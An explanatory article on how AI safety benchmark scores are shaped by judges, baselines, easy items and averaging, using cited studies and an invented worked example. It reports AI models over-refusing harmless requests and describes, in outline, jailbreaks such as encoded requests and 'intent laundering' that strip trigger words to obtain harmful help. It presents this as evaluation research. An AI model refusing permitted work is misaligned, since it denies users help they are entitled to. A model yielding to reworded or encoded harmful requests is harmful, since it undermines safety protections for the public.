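# How baselines, hard cases and averaging change the scores reported on AI safety benchmarks

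## What a safety benchmark score counts

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of requests that researchers send to a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to measure how often it behaves as they think it should. Some requests ask for help with something harmful, such as fraud or harassment, and the model should not provide it. Many benchmarks also include harmless requests, which the model should answer. The score is usually a percentage. Developers report it in system cards, the documents they publish alongside a new model, and academic papers use it to rank models.

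A safety benchmark score depends on the model and on how the people who built the test chose the requests, defined a good reply and combined the results. Two models with the same score can therefore behave quite differently, and one model can get very different scores on two tests that are both meant to measure safety.

### From a request to a score

Each item in a benchmark consists of a test prompt and a rule for scoring the reply. The model replies to the prompt, and a judge decides whether the reply counts as safe, or as a refusal. The judge may be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or a second language model. Most judges return 1 for one kind of reply and 0 for the other. The score for n items is the mean of these verdicts, (v₁ + … + vₙ) / n.

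Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) documented each of these steps in detail in *SORRY-Bench*. They assembled 440 harmful requests, ten in each of 44 categories that include self-harm, fraud and legal advice from an unqualified source, and collected replies to all of them from each of 56 models. A small language model, which they had trained further on human verdicts, then sorted every reply into "fulfillment" or "refusal". The main score is the fulfillment rate, the share of replies that gave substantial help with the request, so a lower score is safer. GPT-4o scored 30%, or roughly 130 of its 440 replies.

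The judge makes mistakes, and these affect the score. Xie and colleagues compared candidate judges with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement: 0 means no better than chance and 100% means perfect agreement. Their trained judge reached 81.0%, GPT-4o with no extra training reached 78.9%, and a simple search for stock refusal phrases reached only 37.3%.

Changing the judge can even change the models' ranking. In *Do-Not-Answer*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had both people and GPT-4 grade the same replies from six models to 939 risky questions. People judged 98.5% of ChatGPT's replies harmless and 98.3% of Claude's. GPT-4 judged 97.7% of ChatGPT's replies harmless and 98.3% of Claude's, which put Claude ahead. The score of the weakest model, ChatGLM2, was 90.9% with human judges and 92.9% with GPT-4. All six models are from 2023, but the same problem can affect newer models,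 because a small disagreement between judges is enough to swap two places when scores are this close.

Some judges give grades instead of a yes or no, so calculating a pass rate requires a cut-off. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University, averages the scores of two language-model judges that both use a five-point rubric. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of that leaderboard, converted the averages into pass or fail and counted a reply as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks. A reply fails if one judge gives it full marks and the other grades it one step lower. The paper describes this rule as conservative, which is fair, since it can only lower a model's figure relative to the plain average of the grades. But the audit's pass rate and the leaderboard's average grade are different quantities, even though they come from the same replies.

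### The harmful arm and the benign arm

The harmful arm of a benchmark contains requests the model should refuse, or at least not help with, and the benign arm contains requests it should answer. *Do-Not-Answer* and *SORRY-Bench* have only a harmful arm. A benign arm is used to detect over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. Its most useful items are requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process.

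Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reports results on harmful and benign requests side by side. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 reports that the new model gave harmless replies to 98.76% of requests that broke the company's usage policy, compared with 97.27% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4. Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of benign requests, compared with 0.05% for Opus 4. A higher figure is better for harmful requests, and a lower one is better for benign requests. Anthropic still used this pairing in July 2026, when it described Claude Opus 5 by its harmless response rate on harmful requests and its over-refusal rate on benign ones.

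It can be unclear whether a higher score means a safer model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Do-Not-Answer* page republishes that benchmark's verdicts, with 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a safe one. It ranks the models by their mean verdict, under the label "accuracy", so ChatGLM2, which gave the most harmful replies, comes first at 0.091, and LLaMA-2, which gave the fewest, comes last at 0.003. The page also labels GPT-4's polite refusal to tell a dirty joke "incorrect". The numbers are right, but anyone who relies on the labels will read the ranking backwards.

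### Harmless replies that are not refusals

Reports on the harmful arm use several counts that sound interchangeable:

- The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines.
- The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that obtain a harmful reply. The fulfillment rate in *SORRY-Bench* is a close relative.
- The harmless response rate is the share of replies that the judge does not find harmful. If one judge decides both, it equals 100% minus the attack success rate.
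- "Not_unsafe", the metric in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), is the share of replies in which a grading model finds no output that violates OpenAI's policy.

The refusal rate and the attack success rate don't always add up to 100%, because a reply can be neither a refusal nor harmful. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) put 50 harmful chemistry requests to several models, three times each. They used a keyword search to find explicit refusals and a separate panel of language-model judges to decide which replies were harmful. Asked directly, with no trick wording, GPT-5.2 refused 98.7% of the time and gave a harmful reply the other 1.3%. GPT-6-Luna gave harmful replies only 2.7% of the time, but it explicitly refused just 46.0% of the time. Of its 150 replies, 4 were harmful and 69 were refusals, so at least 77 were neither. Lee and colleagues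 note that such a reply may be incomplete or technically wrong, and that their totals can't show what the 77 contained. GPT-6-Luna therefore looks about as safe as GPT-5.2 when scored on attack success, but less than half as safe when scored on refusals.

Wang and colleagues built the distinction into their labels. Besides a verdict of harmful or harmless, every reply in *Do-Not-Answer* received one of six types:

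- the model declines;
- it disputes an assumption in the question;
- it presents more than one side;
- it answers cautiously, with a disclaimer;
- it says that it cannot know or is unsure;
- it does as asked.

The benchmark treats the first five types of reply as generally harmless, though only the first is an outright refusal. Many of the harmless replies were of the other four types. When asked for help with something illegal, the open-source models disputed the request about as often as they declined it, so they would have scored lower if only outright refusals had counted as harmless.

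Wang and colleagues also found 26 replies from ChatGLM2 and Vicuna whose type did not match the verdict. Some declined at first and then laid out a harmful strategy. In 13 others, the model did as asked without causing harm, for example when it agreed to interpret a user's blood test but had not been given the results.

A benchmark's makers decide what separates fulfillment from refusal. Xie and colleagues count a reply as fulfillment if it gives usable help, even if it begins with "I'm sorry" before giving the instructions. They count any reply that does not resolve the request as refusal, including nonsense. The table below applies three scoring rules to the same replies.

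| Reply to a harmful request | Search for refusing phrases | *SORRY-Bench* rule | Harmful or harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An apology and nothing else | refusal | refusal | harmless |
| General safety advice, no apology | not a refusal | refusal | harmless |
| Garbled text | not a refusal | refusal | harmless |
| An apology, then usable instructions | refusal | fulfillment | harmful |
| Usable instructions | not a refusal | fulfillment | harmful |

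Because the rule counts garbled text as refusal, a low rate of harmful replies can come from incapacity as well as from good judgement, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone. Xie and colleagues also rewrote their requests in codes, such as the numbers that computers use to store letters. Mistral-7B fulfilled 67% of the plain requests and practically none of the coded ones. The team found that most models could not understand or carry out the encoded requests and often produced nonsense. GPT-4o's fulfillment rate instead rose from 30% to 42% on the same code, possibly because it could read it better.

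Developers have since moved away from treating refusal as the goal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose among a direct answer, a refusal that points to alternatives, and a "safe completion", which gives general guidance without the dangerous detail. They graded safety as 0 or 1 and, for safe replies only, graded helpfulness separately on a scale from 1 to 4, where a bare refusal gets a 1. For comparison, they trained two otherwise matching models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. On malicious prompts the two had similar safety scores, but the second scored more than a point higher on helpfulness, a difference that the safety scores alone would hardly have shown.

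*UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, splits its "non-harmful rate" into refusals and safe output produced without refusing. GPT-5 had a higher non-harmful rate than Gemini 2.5 on every task, and most of GPT-5's non-harmful results were refusals. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses one judge to check replies for unsafe content and another to check the same replies for refusal, and it averages each judge's rates separately.

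Developers do not use consistent terms for what these scores count. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main metric for harmful requests is the "safe completion rate", which covers the model's actions as well as its words. For jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, the same card reports how often the model "successfully refused to provide unsafe assistance". In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither description of the jailbreak results makes clear whether a harmless reply that never declines would count. In its addendum, Anthropic similarly takes the higher harmless response rate of Claude Opus 4.1 as a sign that the model "more reliably refuses" harmful requests. That may well be true, but a harmless response rate does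 not establish it.

The same ambiguity can lower a model's score on harmless prompts. *SafeSearch* (2025) used 300 prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, to test models that search the web. When asked about harmless compounds, one model offered safe alternatives that would still make an impressive visual effect. The judge, following OR-Bench's instructions, labelled this a refusal, though the researchers thought the reply was arguably informative and helpful. If the prompt had been harmful, a judge would probably have passed a similar reply as harmless.

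### Three choices and one example

Even with a perfect judge and an agreed definition of a good reply, three choices affect what a score means. The first is which baseline to compare the score with, because even refusing every request earns some score. The second is which items to include, because nearly every model scores high on a test full of easy requests. The third is how to average the verdicts, because a plain mean over all items gives the largest group of items the most weight.

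An invented test of 1,000 items, which the following sections reuse, illustrates these choices. The harmful arm has 800 requests, of which 700 are plain and 100 disguise their purpose, for example as research for a novel. The benign arm has 200 harmless requests, of which 150 are ordinary and 50 look harmful. To keep the arithmetic simple, each model either refuses a request outright or answers it in full, so its refusal rate on the harmful arm equals its harmless response rate there. A correct reply is a refusal in the harmful arm and an answer in the benign arm.

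| Kind of request | Items | Correct replies, model A | Correct replies, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 700 | 693 | 686 |
| Disguised harmful | 100 | 60 | 85 |
| Ordinary harmless | 150 | 150 | 147 |
| Harmless but looks harmful | 50 | 45 | 30 |
| All items | 1,000 | 948 | 948 |

Both models score 94.8%. But model A gives harmful help on 40 of the 100 disguised requests and model B on 15, while model B refuses 20 of the 50 harmless requests that look harmful and model A only 5. The totals agree because model B's lead of 25 on the disguised requests cancels model A's leads of 7, 3 and 15 on the other three kinds. Somebody worried about determined misuse would want model B. Model A would be less frustrating for a service that gets many innocent questions about medicines or computer security. Neither could tell which model to choose from the total score alone.

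## What a model that refuses everything would score

A constant policy gives the same response to every item, such as refusing every request or answering every request. A model can therefore match a constant policy's score without telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The highest score a constant policy can get is the majority-class baseline, which comes from always giving the response that is correct most often in the test set.

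In the invented test, 800 of the 1,000 requests are harmful, so a one-line program that refuses everything would score 80%. Answering everything would score 20%. Models A and B both scored 94.8%, 14.8 points above refusing everything.

Researchers often report F1 instead of accuracy when one class is much larger than the other, but it doesn't help here. F1 combines precision, the share of refusals that were correct, with recall, the share of harmful requests that the model refused: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A model that refuses everything has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1, so its F1 for the "refuse" class is 1.6 / 1.8 = 0.89, compared with 0.967 for both Model A and Model B. The formula has no term for harmless requests that the model answered correctly, so a model that answers none of them can still score well.

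A model that refuses everything scores 100% on a benchmark that contains only harmful requests, so no model can beat that baseline. On *SORRY-Bench*, its fulfillment rate would be 0%. Such a benchmark can still identify models that give harmful help, but a perfect score doesn't establish that a model recognises harm.

Always giving the same answer can also score well outside refusal tests. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to look for flaws in multiple-choice questions and compared their verdicts with human labels. Flaws were rare in exam questions written for students, so always answering "not flawed" agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. SAQUET, an existing tool for finding such flaws, also reached 93%, and GPT-5 reached 87%. By Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, the constant answer got 0, GPT-5 got 0.30 and SAQUET got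 0.48. On a different task, checking whether a question had already appeared online, always answering "flawed" had an F1 of 0.70 and a kappa of 0, while the best real system had an F1 of 0.68 and a kappa of 0.44.

Balepur and colleagues printed the constant policies as rows in their tables, so a reader can catch the problem. But researchers can print such a row and still judge a model against a weaker baseline. In *SESSIONINTENTBENCH*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can infer what online shoppers want. No model in their main comparison beat the majority row's accuracy on any of the four tasks. On the fourth task, always giving the most common label scored 63.15%, but they describe the best fine-tuned model, at 55.81%, as just above random guessing, which scored 54.38%.

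### Measures that give a constant policy no credit

Four measures correct for the baseline in different ways:

- Rescaled accuracy = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline). It is 0 at the majority-class baseline and 1 for a perfect score.
- Balanced accuracy = (success rate on the harmful arm + success rate on the benign arm) / 2.
- Harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless ones.
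- Cohen's kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). Here the agreement is between the model's choices and the correct ones. The expected agreement is what would result if the model refused just as many requests but picked them at random.

Model A refuses 753 of the 800 harmful requests (94.1%) and answers 195 of the 200 harmless ones (97.5%). Its balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, 95.8%, and its harm gap is 0.941 − 0.025 = 0.916. A refuses 758 of the 1,000 requests, and refusing that many at random would be correct at an expected rate of 0.8 × 0.758 + 0.2 × 0.242 = 0.655. A's overall accuracy is 0.948, so its kappa is (0.948 − 0.655) / (1 − 0.655) = 0.85.

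Model B refuses 771 harmful requests (96.4%) and answers 177 harmless ones (88.5%), which gives a balanced accuracy of 92.4% and a harm gap of 0.849. It refuses 794 requests in all, so its expected agreement is 0.676 and its kappa is 0.84.

| Measure | Refuse everything | Answer everything | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 20% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| F1 for "refuse" | 0.89 | 0 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
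| Rescaled accuracy | 0 | −3 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% | 95.8% | 92.4% |
| Harm gap | 0 | 0 | 0.916 | 0.849 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Rescaled accuracy shows how far a model's accuracy is from the baseline, but it cannot distinguish A from B, because two models with equal accuracy also have equal rescaled accuracy.

A and B tie on accuracy because B gives 18 more correct replies to the harmful requests and A gives 18 more to the harmless ones. A scores higher on balanced accuracy, which gives each set of requests half the weight regardless of its size. Each of the 200 harmless requests therefore counts four times as much as each of the 800 harmful ones.

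The harm gap is balanced accuracy on a different scale. When the correct reply is a refusal for harmful prompts and an answer for benign ones, balanced accuracy is (harmful refusal rate + 1 − benign refusal rate) / 2. Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives the harm gap.

Kappa is nearly the same for the two models. It adjusts overall accuracy, on which they tie, for the agreement expected by chance. B scores slightly lower only because it refuses more often, which raises chance agreement on a test made up mostly of harmful requests. Kappa therefore depends on the mix of requests, as accuracy does. If the benign arm grew to 800 items and both models kept their success rates, accuracy would be 95.8% for A and 92.4% for B. With arms of equal size, rescaled accuracy, kappa and the harm gap all have the same value, which is 0.916 for A and 0.849 for B.

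The harm gap also has a weakness, because it counts only refusals. In the chemistry test by Lee and colleagues, GPT-6-Luna seldom gave harmful replies but explicitly refused fewer than half of the requests. Its harm gap there could not have exceeded 0.46, even if it had refused no harmless requests. For a model trained to give safe partial answers, balanced accuracy based on harmless replies is fairer, although it no longer converts into the harm gap.

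A benchmark that counts harmless replies can also give a perfect score to a model that answers every message with "Thank you for your question." None of the replies is harmful, so the model gets a perfect score on the harmful arm. It also gets a perfect score on the benign arm if the judge there looks only for refusals. Xie and colleagues' rule counts any reply that does not resolve the request as a refusal, so applying it to the benign arm would lower the model's score. Grading the benign replies for helpfulness would also lower it.

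### What a missing benign arm can hide

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, measured how much it matters to include harmless requests in tests of one kind of attack. The attacker transforms the text of a harmful request, hoping the model can still read it but will no longer react as its safety training intended. Tests of such attacks usually send only harmful requests. Of eleven papers on these attacks that the team read in full, only one reported how often the model wrongly treated transformed harmless requests as unsafe.

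The team took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and its 100 harmless requests on matching themes. They sent each request to four open models, once in plain text and once transformed, and used a language model to judge which replies were refusals. The four models are small by current standards, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Harmful refused, plain | Harmful refused, transformed | Harmless refused, plain | Harmless refused, transformed | Harm gap, plain | Harm gap, transformed |
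|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

On harmful requests, the gap between the models' highest and lowest refusal rates is 0.57 in plain text but only 0.08 on transformed text. Zhang and colleagues simulated four identical models answering 100 prompts each and found a typical gap of 0.04, with 95% of simulations at or below 0.07, so 0.08 is barely more than chance would produce. On harmless requests, the gap grows from 0.15 in plain text to 0.69 on transformed text.

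Llama refused 99 of the 100 transformed harmful requests and 99 of the 100 harmless ones, so its harm gap fell from 0.82 to 0.00, the same as for a model that refuses every request. A ranking based only on the transformed harmful requests would still place Llama as the safest model.

Mistral's results are a reason to report both refusal rates and not just the gap between them. Its harm gap fell from 0.37 to 0.28, a change too small to distinguish from no change with this many prompts. But the model went from answering most harmful requests to refusing most harmless ones, which a user would notice at once.

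Leaving out the benign arm can also hide an improvement. Tülu's developers published versions of the model from three successive stages of its training. Between the first stage and the last, refusal of transformed harmful requests fell from 0.99 to 0.94, a difference of five requests that could be due to chance, while refusal of transformed harmless requests fell from 0.79 to 0.48. The harm gap therefore rose by 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.38. Someone who tested only the harmful arm would have concluded that nothing had changed, or that the model had become slightly less safe.

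These attacks usually put the transformed text inside a short message saying that the text is encoded, and some of the effect comes from that message. When the team put it around plain text, Llama's harm gap dropped from 0.83 to 0.16. Qwen's hardly changed, and its losses came from the altered characters.

Zhang and colleagues say that with 100 prompts per cell they cannot distinguish differences below roughly 0.15, and they make no claim about larger models. A second transformation left Llama with a harm gap of 0.18, so the gap collapsed completely in only one model under one transformation. Refusal of transformed harmful requests was above 0.9 for every model in the table, so the data can't settle whether the transformation makes a model treat the two arms alike or only pushes refusal in the harmful arm close to its maximum. The team also chose its thresholds and transformations using the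 same 200 prompts on which it reports results.

The judge had instructions to count a reply as a refusal if it only repeated the request or was irrelevant to it. Two other language models relabelled a sample of replies and classed 63% and 49% of the judge's refusals as replies of this kind, so "refused" in the table is probably closer to "did not engage". Leaving out the replies that only repeated the request made almost no difference to Llama's result. The distinction hardly affects the comparison between the arms, since a model that fails to engage with either arm is not distinguishing between them, but it would matter a lot for explaining why Llama behaved this way.

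### When the two errors have different costs

Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether refusing all transformed text is wrong, since few legitimate users send it. They argue that a measure of whether a model can distinguish harm is poor if it gives the same score to a model that can and one that can't. That seems right. But for someone deciding which model to release, the consequences matter, and a harmful reply may be much worse than a wrongful refusal, so giving the two arms equal weight is a value judgement.

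The objection is correct, and it can change which model is preferable on the invented test. Suppose one harmful reply does as much damage as c wrongful refusals. Model A gives 47 harmful replies and refuses 5 harmless requests, so its errors do as much damage as 47c + 5 wrongful refusals. For Model B, the total is 29c + 23. The two totals are equal when c = 1, and B does less damage whenever c is larger. So anyone who thinks a harmful reply is even slightly worse than a wrongful refusal should prefer B on this test, although A does better on balanced accuracy, the harm gap and kappa.

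Balanced accuracy favours A because, with 800 harmful items and 200 harmless ones, it counts one wrongful refusal as heavily as four harmful replies, which corresponds to c = 0.25. Few people designing a safety test would deliberately choose that ratio.

There is a good reply to this, which is that nobody should assume real users send harmful requests 80% of the time. Test makers collect harmful requests because they want to measure rare failures precisely. To estimate costs in use, one needs p, the share of real requests that are harmful, as well as c:

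expected cost per request = p × c × (rate of harmful replies) + (1 − p) × (rate of wrongful refusals)

A gives harmful replies to 5.875% of harmful requests and B to 3.625%, a difference of 2.25 points. A refuses 2.5% of harmless requests and B refuses 11.5%, a difference of 9 points. The models therefore have the same weighted error when c = (9 / 2.25) × (1 − p) / p, or 4 × (1 − p) / p. By the same method, refusing everything has a lower weighted error than B when c is above about 24.4 × (1 − p) / p.

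| Share of requests that are harmful | A costs least | B costs least | Refusing everything costs least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in the test | c below 1 | c from 1 to 6.1 | c above 6.1 |
| 50% | c below 4 | c from 4 to 24.4 | c above 24.4 |
| 1% | c below 396 | c from 396 to 2,417 | c above 2,417 |

Balanced accuracy corresponds to the middle row with c = 1, where half of all requests are harmful and the two errors are equally bad. When only 1% of requests are harmful, B is the better choice only if one harmful reply is worse than 396 wrongful refusals. That weight would be absurdly high for a joke in bad taste but might be far too low for usable help with a biological weapon, which is also a reason to doubt that one value of c can suit a whole test.

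A high enough penalty for harmful replies makes the useless policy of refusing everything the best one, as the last column shows. With the test's own mix and c = 10, the total penalty is 475 for model A, 313 for model B and 200 for refusing everything. Publishing the error rates for both arms lets readers put in their own values of c and p, so no ratio has to be fixed in advance.

### Chance, and answers without the question

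Many tests of language models are multiple choice, including some that measure dangerous knowledge or truthfulness. Random guessing among k options scores 1/k on average, so chance is 50% with two options and 25% with four. Always choosing the same letter does equally well if the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. The formula for rescaled accuracy still works, with chance as the baseline.

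On a test of hazardous knowledge, the safest score is the one a model would get by guessing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on potentially dangerous biology from the training data of several models and checked whether the models had remained ignorant of it. They used WMDP-Bio, a four-option test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but stands in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. A model that knows nothing should score about 25%. A score of 5% would be a warning sign, because a model has to recognise the right answers to avoid them so consistently. If refusals count as wrong answers, a model that refuses everything scores 0%, which is not evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

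O'Brien and colleagues trained their comparison model on unfiltered data until it reached 50% on this test. On a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, that is (0.50 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.33. But chance may be too low a baseline. When the team gave three models the answer options without the questions, all three picked the correct option for 405 questions, 31.8% of the test. Three independent random guessers would all be right on about 1.6% of questions. The team therefore also built a "robust" subset of the test and a fill-in version.

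Hiding part of the input in this way is an old check. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) applied it to tests in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. They trained a model on the second sentence alone, which should have made the task impossible, but it beat the majority-class baseline on six of ten datasets. On SNLI, the largest, it scored 69.0% against a baseline of 34.3%, while the best published system, which had both sentences, scored 89.3%. The model without the first sentence therefore achieved nearly two-thirds of that system's lead over the baseline. Crowdworkers had written SNLI's second sentences to fit each label, and particular words indicated which label was correct.

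TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, has had the same problem. Its original multiple-choice version paired one correct answer with several incorrect ones. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that two rules of thumb could in theory score 79.6% with the question hidden. The first rule eliminates any option whose truth would make another option true as well, since only one can be correct. For example, if two options make the same claim in different words, both must be wrong. The second rule picks the option least like the rest. Turner calculated the theoretical score on 256 questions. A language model applying the rules scored 66.6%, compared with 22.4% for random guessing.

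TruthfulQA's makers responded with a version that has only two options per question, announced in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025). They argued that earlier results were probably still valid. Models performed similarly on both versions, and nearly all did better with two options, so the extra options did not seem to have been giving them useful clues.

The two versions have different chance scores, which weakens this argument. If scores are rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, a model that scores 80% on both versions gets 0.60 on the new one and 0.74 on the old one. Assuming the model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, it did better on the old version than its knowledge can explain. Similar raw scores are therefore compatible with models having used the clues, but they don't prove it, since models may be able to rule out some wrong options easily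 without them.

The answer options in the new version also contained clues to the correct answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model on the options from half of the questions, without the questions. The model then chose correctly for 83% of the other half. The same method reached 39% on MMLU, a four-option test of academic knowledge.

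A much simpler method also works. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) describes each answer by six surface features, such as its length, its hedging and the number of negations. A basic statistical classifier using only these features identified the correct answer 68.9% of the time, or 62.5% without the negation count. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. According to the same page, 68.9% is higher than the scores of 16 of the 18 models on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard, but the two figures measure different things.

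Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the honest answer to questions about misconceptions, so some of this pattern is hard to avoid. They dropped the pairs that contributed most to it, which left 476 of the 790 and brought their classifier down to 52.2%. The ranking of 14 open models on this cleaned set stayed largely the same, with a rank correlation of 0.915, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who used the full set to compare models, but less so for anyone who took a score of 70% to mean that a model was well above guessing.

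A high score without the question proves that clues exist, but as Chandak and colleagues note, it doesn't prove that models rely on them when they have the question. The clues also may not be superficial. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined what models wrote while choosing among options with the question hidden. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the models had worked out the hidden question in 83% of the cases they got right and in 9% of those they got wrong. Inferring the question from the options takes knowledge, so Balepur and colleagues flag an item as having a shortcut only if models solve it from the options and fail to guess the question.

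The equivalent check for a refusal test would be a rule based on a superficial feature of the request, such as its length. Zhang and colleagues found that harmful requests in JailbreakBench average 86.0 characters and harmless ones 73.8. A randomly chosen harmful request is longer than a randomly chosen harmless one about 65% of the time, so length alone gives some information about which requests are harmful. When the researchers matched the two sets on length, the harm gaps changed by at most 0.024, which rules out length as the explanation for their results. A rule that refuses any request containing words like "bomb" or "kill" would probably be a stronger baseline, at least until the harmless set includes requests written to look harmful.

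## How easy requests raise a score

A rule that refuses every request containing an alarming word does well only if most of a test's harmful requests contain one. The people who assemble the test decide how many harmful requests contain such words and how many requests are easy for other reasons, so a plain average score depends on those decisions.

### The score as a weighted sum

Suppose the items fall into k strata, each a group of items of one kind or one level of difficulty. The average over all items is then

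score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

where s₁ is the model's success rate on the first stratum and w₁ is that stratum's share of the items. The success rates depend on the model, but the benchmark's author sets the shares. This arithmetic applies to most of the field: *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a survey of 210 safety benchmarks, found that 79% use proportions of yes-or-no outcomes as their main or only measure.

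In the invented test, model A refuses 99% of the plain harmful requests and 60% of the disguised ones. Plain requests make up 87.5% of the harmful requests, so A's overall refusal rate on harmful requests is 0.875 × 0.99 + 0.125 × 0.60 = 94.1%. Model B refuses 98% of the plain requests and 85% of the disguised ones. In the table, only the proportions of plain and disguised requests change.

| Harmful arm | Share of plain requests | Model A | Model B |
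|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and disguised in equal numbers | 50% | 79.5% | 91.5% |
| 700 plain, 100 disguised (the original test) | 87.5% | 94.1% | 96.4% |
| 1,400 plain, 100 disguised | 93.3% | 96.4% | 97.1% |
| 4,900 plain, 100 disguised | 98% | 98.2% | 97.7% |

Doubling the number of plain requests raises A's score to what B's was before, although A does no better on either kind of request. It also cuts B's lead from 2.3 points to 0.7. A is one point better on plain requests and B is 25 points better on disguised ones, so the two models tie when there are 25 plain requests for every disguised one, and A leads when there are more.

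Real categories can differ by even more. *Tulu 3* (2024), the developers' report on the open model Tülu 3, lists several models' refusal rates by category on HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Ministral 8B refused 90.5% of the requests about harassment and bullying but only 27.8% of those about misinformation. It would score 74.8% on a test with three harassment requests for every misinformation request, and 43.5% if that ratio were reversed.

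Some authors give each type of prompt an equal share. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the organisation MLCommons, has 1,000 official prompts for each of 12 hazard categories. Half the prompts imitate "naive" users, who ask for something harmful outright, and half imitate "knowledgeable" users, who add a misleading context, such as a claim to be a safety researcher. Equal shares are easy to explain, but they are still a choice of weights, and here they make financial or medical advice without a disclaimer count as much as help with chemical and biological weapons.

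### Blunt wording

Many benchmark requests are easy because their wording makes it obvious that they are harmful. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) audited HarmBench and AdvBench, an older set of 520 harmful requests. Other researchers have used both to build newer benchmarks, including *SORRY-Bench*.

Golchin and Wetter combined the two sets and extracted the 40 most frequent single words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases. Words like "steal" and phrases like "commit identity theft" and "step-by-step instructions" stood out. They call such wording "triggering cues". Some cues are alarming in themselves, while others become alarming in context. For example, "without getting caught" consists of three ordinary words, but hardly anyone adds it to an innocent request.

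When Golchin and Wetter removed these cues but kept the malicious intent, ten models that had seldom given harmful help gave it for most of the requests. So a high score on the original wording is poor evidence that a model will refuse a request with the same intent but different wording.

A model that reacts to alarming words should also refuse many harmless requests that contain them. *SSP-Bench* (2026), which tests models on freshly generated prompts, found that models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more borderline harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84. The Qwen 3.5 models had safety scores of 98–99% but answered only 78–84% of the harmless prompts. These results are consistent with models reacting to alarming words, but general caution would produce the same pattern, so the correlation doesn't establish that particular words are responsible.

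Tell-tale wording is also a problem in the data used to train safety classifiers. *SEA-Guard* (2026) cites earlier work on machine-written safety data, where harmless examples are often questions and harmful ones are often commands. The paper describes a safety classifier for South-East Asian languages. To filter the training data, its developers trained a simpler classifier that uses the words in a text but ignores their order, and they discarded every example it could label with confidence. This removed about 130,000 of a million examples per language. A similar word-based classifier could also serve as a baseline for a benchmark that includes harmless requests.

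### Near-duplicates

Golchin and Wetter also measured how often requests within each of the two benchmarks resemble one another. They compared every pair of requests within a dataset, using a series of similarity thresholds from 0.7 to 0.99. They counted a request as unique at a given threshold if its similarity to every other request was below that threshold. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on equally large samples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

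At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's requests had a near-identical partner, and at 0.99 over 11% did. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics sample. Duplicates were much less common in HarmBench, where they made up 16% of requests at 0.85, compared with 3.5% of its own mathematics sample.

The results at 0.95 and above are more convincing. Golchin and Wetter acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold for high similarity, and at 0.85 the measure may partly reflect sentence patterns. Requests for tutorials on two different crimes share most of their words, while two arithmetic problems can describe quite different situations. The comparison with GSM8K may therefore be less lenient than Golchin and Wetter intend. But nearly half of the test's 520 requests have a near-identical partner, so it clearly covers fewer than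 520 different intents.

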